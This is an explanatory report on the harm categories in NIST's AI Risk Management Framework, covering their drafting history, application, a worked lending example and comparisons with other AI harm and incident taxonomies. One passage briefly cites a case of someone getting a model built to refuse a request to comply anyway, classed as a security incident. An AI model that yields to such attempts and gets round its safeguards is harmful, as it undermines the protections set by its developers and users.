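# The Harm Categories of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework: People, Organizations and Ecosystems

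## What the framework is and how its three groups of harm are built

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide for organizations that design, develop, deploy or use artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce agency that works on measurement and technical standards, published version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Congress had ordered it in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. Figure 1 of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists examples of the harm AI systems can do in three columns: harm to people, harm to an organization, and harm to an ecosystem.

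NIST wrote the framework for organizations of any size and in any sector. It comes with no certification or penalties, and NIST warned readers during drafting not to treat it as a checklist. Developing it took 18 months and involved more than 240 organizations, according to the press release that VICE quoted in *AI Could ‘Harm the Global Financial System, Supply Chain’*. NIST published a concept paper in December 2021, an initial draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on March 17, and a second draft of the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) on August 18. It also posted the comments it received, so readers can follow how the chart developed. NIST is now revising version 1.0.

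### Risk, harm and the four functions

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how large its consequences would be. The definition comes partly from ISO 31000, the international standard on risk management, under which consequences can be good or bad. When they are bad, NIST describes risk as a function of the magnitude of the harm if the event happens and the likelihood that it happens. Risk managers often multiply the two, but the framework doesn't require this or give any other formula.

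Harm is therefore one part of risk. Figure 1 lists only types of harm, so the organization has to work out how likely and how severe each one would be for a given system.

For that work NIST provides four groups of activities, which it calls functions:

- Govern, as NIST (2022) described it at a workshop, means cultivating a culture of risk management in the organizations that develop, deploy or acquire AI.
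- Map means setting out what a system is for, in what setting people will use it, and what effects could follow.
- Measure means choosing tests and metrics, then tracking known risks, errors and incidents with them.
- Manage means deciding how to respond to each risk, for instance by reducing it, transferring it, avoiding it or accepting it.

Govern applies throughout an organization's AI risk management, while the organization can carry out the other three functions, Map, Measure and Manage, for a single system. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the web edition of the framework's chapter on the functions, adds that the actions under them need not follow a fixed order. An online Playbook suggests actions for each function, and profiles adapt the framework to particular sectors or technologies.

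### The nine entries in Figure 1

Each column of the chart has three entries. Slightly condensed, they are these:

| Harm to people | Harm to an organization | Harm to an ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: a person's civil liberties, rights, physical or psychological safety, or economic opportunity | Business operations | Interconnected and interdependent elements and resources |
| Group or community: for example, discrimination against a part of the population | Security breaches or monetary loss | The global financial system, supply chain, or interrelated systems |
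| Societal: democratic participation or access to education | Reputation | Natural resources, the environment and the planet |

The chart is an image, so text copies of the framework usually lack it, and shortened versions of the chart omit some of its content. For example, an online graphic called *Framing AI risks* replaces NIST's mention of democratic participation and education with "Societal harm" and leaves out the entry on interdependent elements.

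Wrongful arrest is a clear example of harm to an individual, because the person arrested loses their liberty whether or not anyone else is affected. Police have arrested several innocent Black men after facial recognition software misidentified them, as VICE noted in its report on the framework.

Group harm shows up only when one compares people. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision making Charts* (2025) lists hiring software that excludes people of color by filtering candidates on how close they live to work. Any one rejected candidate might have lost the job anyway, so a single rejection is not enough to show the harm.

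In the same charts, the example for the societal entry is an advertising system that shows low-income people only ads for for-profit colleges. This is arguably a group harm too, and the two entries are not sharply separated. The societal entry seems to differ in that it concerns elections and schools, institutions that a whole population depends on, including people no algorithm has singled out.

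The organization column is more familiar to risk managers. A customer service chatbot that angers customers is an example of harm to operations. Chris McClean of the consulting firm Avanade described this case in his notes on NIST's March draft, and suggested counting how many customers a day ask for a human instead and starting a review at, say, 20. In its comments on the second draft, the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research and policy organization, raised the danger of outsiders stealing an AI system, which could fall under security and monetary loss. Its comments also describe a chatbot that embarrasses the company running it by making up false statements about a real person, which fits the reputation entry.

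The first entry in the ecosystem column, "interconnected and interdependent elements and resources", is also the vaguest. A good candidate for what it covers comes from Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, whose *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (2022) pointed to large general-purpose models that serve as the base for applications in many sectors. A flaw in such a model can make all of those applications fail together, even though their owners have never dealt with one another.

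VICE chose the entry on finance and supply chains for its headline. In a hypothetical case, most large shippers use the same forecasting software, and it misjudges demand for all of them in the same week, so goods pile up in some ports and run short in others. The environmental entry covers harm that already occurs. Training a large model takes a lot of electricity, and generating that electricity often produces emissions, an example the Berkeley researchers used.

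### Who or what bears the harm

Each column heading names who or what bears the harm, so readers can place a harm by asking who or what is worse off. NIST does not spell out this rule, but the headings make it clear enough.

The framework groups harms regardless of their cause, likelihood or severity. A wrongful arrest belongs under people whether the fault lay in the training data, the matching software or an officer who trusted the match too readily. The entry for individuals covers both a scheduling error that wastes someone's afternoon and a medical error that kills someone, and the chart doesn't distinguish between them.

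lmodel's *RiskAndHarm*, a data schema that outsiders built from the framework, shows the separation clearly. Its record for a harm has one field for the category (people, organization or ecosystem), another for the subcategory within people, and a third for magnitude. Likelihood is recorded with risks and impacts instead. The schema allows each harm at most one category, though a harm can affect any number of parties. This rule is stricter than anything NIST wrote, and it means that an event causing harm in all three categories would need at least three harm records.

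Such events can arise in ordinary lending. Suppose a lender's model denies credit to all residents of certain neighborhoods, which the Future of Privacy Forum lists under credit discrimination. A woman who would have repaid a loan is refused one. If most of her neighbors belong to the same minority, the group is harmed too. The lender may then have to pay damages, and its reputation suffers. If most other lenders license the same model, residents lose most of their access to credit at once, and if the error is broad enough, the damage spreads to the financial system. This one faulty model would then cause harm in all three columns, covering five of the nine entries.

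The rule applies only to the columns. Within the people column, NIST divides harms by the size of the bearer, from one person up to a society. Within the organization column, the bearer stays the same and most entries describe what it loses, although a security breach is a cause of harm rather than a loss. NIST also doesn't specify whether this organization is the one applying the framework, one of its customers, or an unrelated organization. The stated aim in NIST's March draft was to manage "both enterprise and societal risks", which suggests that the middle column began as the adopter's own risks, but the published heading refers only to "an organization".

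NIST cautions that harm to people, by contrast, may fall on communities that do not use the AI system directly.

### Seven bearers in three columns

Shortly before the chart, NIST gives a longer list of those who can experience harm: individuals, groups, communities, organizations, society, the environment and the planet. The chart puts individuals, groups, communities and society in the people column, where groups and communities share an entry. Organizations have their own column. The environment and the planet share the last entry in the ecosystem column.

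All seven items on the longer list now have a place in the chart, but two of the chart's entries have no match on the list. One covers the financial system and supply chains, and the other covers interdependent elements and resources. The chart is therefore more than a summary of the list, because its third column includes things other than people, organizations and nature.

The wording changes a paragraph later. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the web edition of the chapter, lists the beneficiaries of trustworthy AI as "people (individuals, communities, and society), organizations, and systems/ecosystems", bringing back "systems" and joining it to "ecosystems" with a slash. The overview on the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* instead refers to risks to individuals, organizations and society, listing society separately and omitting ecosystems. "NIST's three categories" can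 therefore mean different lists depending on the source.

### From "systems" to "ecosystems"

The slash is probably left over from the drafts. In March 2022 NIST defined risk by its effect on an "entity", which could be an individual, group or community, or a system, process or organization. That list did not include society or the environment. The chart's third column covered harm to systems, such as large-scale damage to finance or the global supply chain.

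The Berkeley researchers found this hard to apply. In their letter of April 28, 2022, Barrett and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether emissions from training AI models counted as an impact on "systems" or belonged somewhere else. They were also unsure whether the chart covered societal impacts at all, such as those that arise when several systems interact. They recommended a fourth column, "Harms to society or the environment", or at the very least a clarification. (Their letter calls the chart Figure 3. In the March draft it is Figure 2; it became Figure 3 in August and Figure 1 in the final version.)

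By August NIST had rewritten the column's list of what could be harmed, removing systems and processes and adding society, the environment and the planet. The column kept its old name for some months. The Berkeley group wrote again in September, in UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), and commended NIST for adding environmental and ecosystem harms under the heading "harm to a system". The caption in the August draft still referred to benefits for "people, organizations, and systems". NIST changed the last word to "ecosystems" in January 2023.

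NIST never added a fourth column. The final chart covers the environmental half of the request with an entry for nature under ecosystems, but it covers the societal half less clearly. The entry for society, in the people column, concerns democratic participation and education, whereas the Berkeley researchers had asked about effects that arise when several systems interact. The closest match for those effects is the entry on interdependent elements, under ecosystems. Anyone recording such a harm has to decide whether the public or the system it relies on bears the harm, and could defend either choice.

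There isn't enough evidence to credit the letter with the change. NIST says only that the August draft incorporates feedback it had received, and the Berkeley researchers were not the only ones to bring up the environment. In his notes on the March draft, McClean mentioned the energy AI consumes and the mining behind its hardware, but he thought these were known harms that should not be treated as potential risks. NIST's definition of risk can cover a known harm by treating its likelihood as certain and assessing only its magnitude. Still, McClean had noticed a real difference, since most of the chart is about things that might go wrong, and a data center uses electricity even when everything works as intended.

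### Examples, not an inventory

In the March draft, NIST wrote that it had designed the framework to adapt to new risks as they appear, not to list every known risk in advance. Barrett and colleagues argued that adapting is not enough when people have already identified a hazard whose effects would be catastrophic and irreversible. They added that the draft's own functions included procedures for identifying known risks. They proposed that NIST instead disclaim "a complete understanding of all potential risks in advance". The August draft and version 1.0 keep the part about new risks but omit both the clause about known risks and the proposed replacement.

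Every version of the chart's caption begins with "Examples of potential harms". An organization that finds that none of the nine entries applies to its system has therefore not shown that the system is harmless, and readers cannot infer from a harm's absence from the chart how likely or serious NIST considers it.

For example, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the August chart listed damage to reputation as a harm to organizations but not to individuals. It asked NIST to add it to the individual entry, citing the example of a chatbot's false statements about a person. The published entry does not include it. But that person has still suffered a negative impact, which is all that NIST's definition of harm requires, so the harm belongs in the people column even though the chart does not list it.

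## How organizations use the categories

Figure 1 helps an organization work out who bears a harm. The four functions cover what the organization then does about it, and NIST divides them into numbered entries such as Map 1.1 and Measure 2.6. Each entry describes a result, and most do not specify how to achieve it.

### From Map to Manage

Under Map 1.1, an organization documents how the use of a system could affect "individuals, communities, organizations, society, and the planet". This list resembles Figure 1 but leaves out the financial system and supply chains. The heading of Map 5, where the organization assesses these effects, adds groups and drops the planet. Someone working only from the Map entries could easily miss most of the third column of Figure 1, so it helps to keep the figure at hand while listing possible harms.

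Map 5.1 covers the likelihood and magnitude of each effect. The organization can draw on experience with similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the project. The official text provides no scale, but in the Playbook, NIST suggests that organizations set up their own and use it for all their AI systems. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green or as elaborate as an economic simulation. A company that uses one scale throughout can compare its chatbot with its hiring tool, but its "red" may not mean the same as another company's.

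The organization also sets its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will accept to reach its goals. The Playbook recommends setting a maximum level of risk above which the organization will not deploy the system.

In Measure, the grouping changes. NIST arranges most of these entries by the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as safety and fairness, and not by who bears the harm:

- Measure 2.6 calls for regular safety evaluations. The organization has to show that the remaining risk is within its tolerance and that the system can fail safely.
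- Measure 2.11 covers fairness and bias, which makes it the closest match for harm to groups.
- Measure 2.12 covers the environmental impact of training and managing models. Read literally, it would miss a delivery-routing model that makes trucks burn more fuel.

Other entries deal with security and privacy. None deals specifically with credit markets, supply chains, elections or access to education, so an organization that finds such a harm has to devise its own measure. If it can't, Measure 1.1 still requires it to document the risk as unmeasured.

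Under Manage 1.2, organizations then prioritize risks by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. NIST doesn't explain how to weigh a harm in one column against a harm in another. But it does say that where severe harm is already occurring or a risk is catastrophic, development and deployment should stop safely until the organization can manage the risk.

Manage 1.4 requires organizations to document the remaining risks to organizations that acquire the AI system and to its end users. In a bank, the end user may be the loan officer, while the applicant is what NIST calls an affected individual. A literal reading of Manage 1.4 would therefore leave out the applicant. NIST acknowledges elsewhere that remaining risk also falls on affected individuals, and organizations can use the people category to include them.

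### A worked example: the lender

In a hypothetical example, a lender uses a vendor's model to screen 50,000 loan applicants in a year, and the model rejects 1,000 who would have repaid. Of these, 400 come from a subgroup of 10,000 applicants (4%) and 600 from the other 40,000 (1.5%). The lender also faces a 5% yearly chance of a $4 million settlement, an expected cost of $200,000 a year. Several other lenders use the same model.

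| Column | What the lender can record | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 wrongful refusals, at a rate of 4% in the subgroup and 1.5% among other applicants | What a refusal costs the applicant |
| Organization | A 5% yearly chance of a $4 million settlement, plus the lost profit on 1,000 good loans | How much its reputation would suffer |
| Ecosystem | The same errors at several lenders, which could restrict credit across a market | How much of the market uses the model |

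Even the first row involves a choice of method, because its two percentages are shares of all applicants, including those who would have defaulted. Suppose half of the subgroup and three quarters of the others would have repaid. Among people who should have received a loan, the error rates are then 400 out of 5,000 (8%) and 600 out of 30,000 (2%). This makes the subgroup's rate four times the other rate, rather than less than three times. Measure 2.11 doesn't settle which comparison to use. The lender also can't observe whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it would have to estimate these numbers, perhaps by having staff recheck a sample of refusals.

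The same rates give a rough idea of the harm in the third row. If a second lender used a different model that made independent errors at these rates, it would wrongly refuse about 44 of the 1,000 people (8% of 400 plus 2% of 600). If it used the same model, data and cutoff as the first lender, it would refuse all 1,000, and going to another lender would no longer help them.

The lender cannot add the three rows because one is a number of people, another is in dollars, and the third has no number yet. Converting everything to dollars requires a price for a wrongful refusal, which NIST doesn't provide. At $100 each, the refusals come to $100,000, half the lender's expected settlement cost, but at $1,000 each they come to $1 million, five times that cost. The rows also overlap, because a settlement would compensate some applicants for refusals already counted in the first row.

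If the lender instead ranks risks by its own expected settlement cost, harm to applicants and to the credit market counts only where it leads to a lawsuit. The lender could halve the chance of a settlement by requiring applicants to accept arbitration, which would cut its expected cost from $200,000 to $100,000 without reversing any refusals. Correcting the model would look like a waste of money, since it would cost $250,000 a year and save at most $200,000 in settlements.

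The Playbook advises against this, recommending that deployment decisions remain independent of stakeholders' vested financial or reputational interests. The lender could set a separate limit for each category of harm, such as a maximum gap in error rates, a maximum legal exposure and a maximum share of the market using the model. It would still have to choose and defend those limits itself.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

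In July 2024 NIST published a profile for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions for managing them:

1. Easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. Confabulation, or false content that a system presents with confidence
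3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. Data privacy
5. Environmental impacts
6. Harmful bias or homogenization
7. Human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system
8. Information integrity, which includes disinformation
9. Information security
10. Intellectual property
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. Value chain and component integration, which includes third-party parts that nobody can trace

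NIST named some of these after what is harmed and others after the source of the harm, so they don't match the columns of Figure 1. The placements below are an interpretation based on who would be harmed.

| Risk | People | Organization | Ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | A patient gets the wrong treatment because a doctor relied on a false summary | The hospital pays damages | |
| Data privacy | A person's health records leak | The company holding them loses customers | |
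| Environmental impacts | | | Training and running models uses up natural resources |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | A group gets worse decisions | The company faces a lawsuit | Many firms make the same error at once |
| Information security | Criminals steal people's savings | A company has to shut down its systems | An attack on a supplier stops its customers' work |

Most of these risks fit more than one column. Value chain and component integration is harder to assign to any column. A component of unknown origin may not have harmed anyone yet, but its failure could cause harm in any of the three.

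The Profile also separates risks by whether they exist at the level of a model or system, an application (one specific use), or an ecosystem (beyond any single system or organization). Here "ecosystem" refers to the scale of the risk, whereas in Figure 1 it refers to what is harmed. For example, NIST lists effects on labor markets as an ecosystem-level risk, but a worker's job loss belongs in Figure 1's people column.

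Scope is useful mainly for deciding who should act. In the lending example, the vendor can correct the model and the lender can change how its staff use it, but neither can easily stop a whole market from depending on the model. NIST calls this dependence an "algorithmic monoculture" and mentions lending as a setting where it can lead to correlated failures.

The Profile also raises a problem with the people column. Something is a harm only if it leaves someone worse off than some baseline, and people may disagree about which baseline to use for differences between groups. Suppose the lender's staff had wrongly refused 3% of each group before it bought the model, or 300 people in the subgroup and 1,200 others. The model then reduced the total from 1,500 to 1,000 but raised the number in the subgroup from 300 to 400, so the subgroup is worse off than under the old process and everyone else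 is better off. NIST avoids this dispute in its own examples by choosing cases where someone is worse off than they would have been without any AI system.

NIST limited the Profile to risks supported by empirical evidence as of mid-2024. On biological weapons, for instance, it cited research in which language models helped little more than a web search did. That research tested much older models, so an organization estimating the likelihood of this risk today needs newer evidence.

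### Government and sector uses

The US Department of Defense (DoD) uses the NIST framework but not its three harm categories. DoD's voluntary *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* adopts NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI but sorts risks into six factors of its own: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. These factors are subject areas, so harms to different parties can fall under the same factor. For example, the operational factor includes both the organization's reputation and the way people interact with the machine.

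The guide supplies a method, which NIST does not specify. Assessors rate each risk by probability, in four bands from very unlikely to very likely, and by consequence, from minor to extreme. They look up the risk's score in a matrix, choose a response, score the risk again and add up the scores within each factor. In one example, the score for a risk with extreme consequences drops from 12 to 4 when its probability falls from likely to very unlikely.

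Adding scores can make twelve trivial risks equal one grave one. DoD partly guards against this by letting decision makers combine several conditions. In one illustration, they require every risk to score below 6, every factor to total below 30, and the risk of human and environmental harm to be zero. Under the guide, assessors can also add part of one system's risk score to that of a system that depends on it. If the first system has a social score of 7 and the dependency is 30%, they add 2.1 to the second system's social score. This is useful for the interdependent systems in Figure 1's third column, although the percentage is a matter of judgment.

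NIST's next profile also relies on the wider framework. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), dated April 7, proposes a profile for critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power and water on which much else depends. The profile would apply the trustworthiness characteristics, and the note stresses predictable behavior, resistance to attack and systems that fail safely. It doesn't use the three harm categories, which is a little surprising because a failure at a power company is a clear example of harm that spreads through interdependent systems. But the note is only two pages long and the profile is still to come, so NIST could add them.

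On November 4, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence*, a framework for examining how banks use AI. Following an executive order, the agency now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general. The framework has six pillars (purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance) and appears to use neither the AI RMF nor its three harm categories. The OCC tells examiners to look at how AI changes existing risks, such as credit, compliance and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category.

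The OCC does share NIST's interest in consequences. It points out that a simple program with authority to start payments can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists customer impact, reversibility and interdependencies among the factors a bank may consider. Considering them would restore some of the entries in the invented lender's first and third rows. However, the framework is not binding on banks, and it applies mainly to generative AI and AI agents. For a conventional credit-scoring model, examiners would turn first to the agency's guidance on model risk, which the OCC (2026) updated in April.

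### Texas and Colorado

State law can give companies a reason to follow a voluntary framework. Colorado's 2024 AI act required companies using AI for important decisions about consumers to take reasonable care, which they could demonstrate with a risk management program consistent with the AI RMF, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

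Colorado has since repealed that act. The governor signed its replacement on May 14, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency and consumer rights. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the required risk management program and the affirmative defenses, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. A lender may still find the AI RMF useful, but following the framework no longer has the legal role it had under the 2024 act.

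Texas gives NIST's work some legal weight. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates certain uses of AI and sets civil penalties. One of its defenses covers a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized risk framework. Following NIST's guidance isn't enough by itself to qualify for this defense, and the company doesn't have to sort harms into the three groups.

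### Evidence that the categories reduce harm

No public evaluation seems to have tested whether using the three categories reduces harm. In version 1.0, NIST left evaluation of the whole framework to future work and said it intended to work with others on ways to measure its effectiveness. It expected benefits such as clearer documentation and better awareness of effects on communities, but these are mostly improvements in how an organization works, and a lender could achieve them all while still refusing loans to the same people.

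The OECD policy database's entry *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the framework's purpose and structure but reports no results. The DoD guide explains how to score risks but doesn't show that scored systems caused less harm. Adoption figures wouldn't show whether the framework reduces harm either, since an organization can adopt it without changing any decisions.

A useful test of the categories would compare similar organizations that do and don't use them, measuring outcomes such as wrongful loan refusals the same way at each. Comparing only the harms that organizations record themselves could mislead, because a lender that starts looking for harm in all three categories will probably record more at first, even if it is causing less.

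## How the categories compare with other classifications of AI harm

Comparing AI harm across organizations requires them all to count the same things, but existing classifications differ on what to count. This is partly because they use different criteria. Figure 1 groups harms by who or what bears them, while other schemes group them by kind or cause, and some first distinguish actual harm from potential harm.

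### Who is harmed: NIST's guide from 2012

The closest relative of Figure 1 is a decade older and also comes from NIST. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), known as SP 800-30, explains how federal agencies and other organizations can assess risks to their information systems. It gives examples of harm in five groups:

- Operations: failure to carry out the organization's work, penalties for breaking rules, direct costs, and damage to trust or reputation
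- Assets: damage to or loss of buildings, equipment, data or intellectual property
- Individuals: injury or death, mistreatment, identity theft, loss of personal information, and damage to reputation
- Other organizations: penalties, costs, and damage to trust or reputation
- The nation: damage to critical infrastructure, interruption of government, and harm to national security

The guide's list of harms to individuals already included damage to reputation, which the Federation of American Scientists asked NIST to add to Figure 1 ten years later. The guide also separates the organization doing the assessment from other organizations, which Figure 1 does not. But it has no group for communities or the environment, and its examples don't include discrimination, probably because it is about security. A security breach can hurt anyone whose data is in the system, whereas a hiring model can disadvantage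 one part of the population even when it works as designed.

SP 800-30 adds a severity scale with five levels, from very low to very high. For individuals, minor harm counts as low, and significant harm that doesn't threaten life counts as moderate. Death or a life-threatening injury counts as high, which NIST describes as "severe or catastrophic". Very high is for events with several effects of that severity. Assessors then use a matrix to combine severity with likelihood. A very likely event with a moderate impact is a moderate risk, and a very unlikely event with a very high impact is a low risk.

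The scale works less well for harms that are small for each person but affect many people. In the lending example, an assessor might reasonably call one wrongful refusal minor. NIST gives no rule for comparing a thousand such refusals with a single serious injury.

### What kind of harm: the sociotechnical taxonomy

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, built their classification from research literature. They collected 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and recorded how each described harm. They then merged overlapping terms, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the results into five types:

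- Representational harm occurs when a system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group. In one study they cite, online ads mentioning an arrest appeared more often in searches for names associated with Black people.
- Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, opportunities or resources, such as jobs or housing, from a group that is already disadvantaged.
- Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups, as speech recognition sometimes does.
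- Interpersonal harm occurs when technology damages relations between people, for instance by making stalking easier.
- Social-system harm affects society more broadly, for example by spreading false information or increasing inequality.

These types separate harms that Figure 1 puts together. Suppose the lender's model wrongly refuses loans to members of a minority, and its telephone assistant fails to recognize speech in their accent. Both are group harms in Figure 1, but in the taxonomy the refusals are allocative harms and the assistant's failures are quality-of-service harms. The distinction is useful because the lender would have to change its credit decisions to fix the first and its speech recognition to fix the second.

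The taxonomy does not cover a company's own losses, such as the cost of a security breach, so a company using only this list would overlook them. Ranking risks by expected lawsuits has the opposite problem, because it overlooks harms to others that are unlikely to lead to a suit.

Shelby and colleagues' five types of harm can overlap, and they found more than one type in about 80% of the articles. They warn that any taxonomy can draw attention away from the harms it leaves out. Their sources were mainly academic and reflected mostly Eurocentric views, so the taxonomy could be missing harms that researchers had not yet described or that community groups had described elsewhere.

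### What caused the harm

Shelby and colleagues also found that taxonomies of system failures help in examining how a particular technology might go wrong, but are often of limited use for anticipating who or what would be harmed. Figure 1 has the opposite limitation because it identifies who or what is harmed without specifying the cause.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database that classifies risks by cause and subject. Its compilers searched for existing classifications of AI risk, extracted the risks from each and coded them under a common scheme. At its launch in August 2024 it held 777 entries from 43 documents, and by the spring of 2025 it held more than 1,600 from 65. The same risk may be counted more than once, because each document's description of it gets its own entry.

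For cause, coders record whether a human or an AI system produced the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. They also assign the risk to one of seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction, which includes relying too much on AI
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
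7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

Intent can change a risk's domain. A false election date belongs under misinformation if a chatbot invents it, but under malicious actors if a political operative uses a chatbot to spread it. Voters who believe the date are equally badly off in both cases, and Figure 1 would put both in the same place.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) divides AI harm by cause more finely. *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* describes six mechanisms drawn from real incidents. The three intentional ones are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The unintentional ones are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and harm from how people fit a system into its setting. The mechanisms can overlap. When police arrest the wrong person because an officer trusted a faulty facial recognition match, both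 the software and human oversight have failed.

The line between misuse and a security incident can also depend on the product. In a presentation for NIST, Sean McGregor of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI harms, gave the example of a hosted model built to refuse a certain request. If someone gets the model to comply anyway, he counts that as a security incident. Without the safeguard, the same request would be misuse.

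NIST's current work on incidents also starts from the cause of harm. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 and published the findings that November as Internal Report 8621. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the announcement of that report, uses "super intelligence" (SI) where NIST previously wrote "AI". It distinguishes cyberattacks on SI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It doesn't mention people, organizations and ecosystems as categories.

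NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned lines of work, one on attacks and one on misuse and malfunction. The second concentrates on harm to national security and public safety. This is a narrower range of harms than Figure 1 covers, so a wrongful loan refusal would be unlikely to be a priority.

### Whether harm has happened

An organization filling in Figure 1 before launch can list harms that may never occur. People recording incidents have to decide which events to include, because a database that listed such harms would be hard to use for counting actual harm.

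Under CSET's AI Harm Framework, published in 2023, coders look for four elements: an AI system, an entity that experienced harm or could have, a harm, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behavior. They distinguish harm that occurred from near misses and from harm that could occur. They also separate tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. CSET's *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* reports that researchers used the framework to classify more than 200 events from the AI Incident Database.

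The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, makes actual harm the dividing line. Under OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of a listed kind. The list covers:

- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
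- violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

In the OECD's scheme, a hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The OECD also defines serious incidents, serious hazards and disasters, so its scheme includes severity. In 2025 it followed these definitions with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, which cover the circumstances of an incident and the system involved as well as the harm.

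The European Union's AI Act sets a higher threshold. Under Article 3(49), a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

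The Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, so a company has a reason to argue that an event doesn't meet this definition. It has no such reason when filling in a voluntary chart.

The three tests can classify the same event differently. If hospital software recommended a fatal dose and a nurse noticed before giving it, CSET's coders would record a near miss, and the event would be a hazard under the OECD's definitions. It would not be a serious incident under the EU's definition, because nobody was hurt. If the nurse didn't notice and the patient died, the event would count as actual harm under all three.

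These differences make it hard to combine records from different sources. In its report on the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting about serious AI incidents, the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society (2026) called definitions of AI incidents "inconsistent and unclear". The report also lists an unresolved dispute over whether incident management should be precautionary or purely reactive. A count of injuries is enough for responding after harm occurs, but acting earlier requires records of hazards.

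At its workshop, NIST also presented a possible remedy, ISO/IEC 25870, an international standard on the data elements for reporting AI incidents. The standard uses a single definition and covers only incidents related to harm. Shared fields would make reports easier to compare, but the people filling them in could still disagree about whether a particular harm occurred.

### One case under every scheme

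Researchers tested how seven AI products answered common questions from voters before the 2026 US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. The researchers judged that 5.9% of answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers on voting a third of the time, Copilot a quarter and ChatGPT a tenth.

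The researchers took their questions from popular Google searches, so real voters probably received similar answers. But the researchers asked the questions themselves, and their report identifies no voter who lost a vote because of the answers. The placements below are interpretations based on that evidence.

| Scheme | What it sorts by | The wrong voting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 1 | Who or what could be harmed | Society, through democratic participation, and individual voters |
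| NIST, SP 800-30 | Who or what could be harmed, with severity | Individuals, although lost voting rights are not among the examples |
| Shelby and colleagues | Kind of harm | Social-system harm |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Cause and subject | Misinformation; unintentional, caused by AI after deployment |
| CSET, six mechanisms | Cause | AI failure |
| NIST, incident workshop | Cause | Malfunction |
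| CSET, AI Harm Framework | Whether harm occurred, and whether it is tangible | Possible intangible harm |
| OECD | Whether harm occurred, with severity | Hazard |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Whether serious harm occurred | Not a serious incident |

The study also found that in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of the answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Shelby and colleagues would probably call this a quality-of-service harm, because Spanish speakers get a less useful product and have to spend more time finding the information elsewhere. In Figure 1 it is harm to a group, which a company would miss if it recorded only "society" for the whole study.

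Some of the placements would change if there were evidence that a voter had relied on a wrong answer and lost the chance to vote. CSET's coders could record an intangible harm that occurred, and the OECD's category could change from hazard to incident if the lost vote counted as a violation of rights. The EU definition still wouldn't cover it, since the third result refers to EU law, which doesn't apply to a US election. Even in a European election, someone would have to show that the wrong answer led to a breach of a legal obligation, and a voter's mistake alone might not be enough.

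That evidence would be hard to collect. Suppose 10,000 people each ask one voting question and 590 of them (5.9%) get an answer that could mislead them. If one in ten of those 590 acts on the answer without checking it, 59 people lose their vote. Some may never find out why, especially if the answer left out a step and their ballot was invalidated as a result. An incident database could therefore contain none of these 59 cases.

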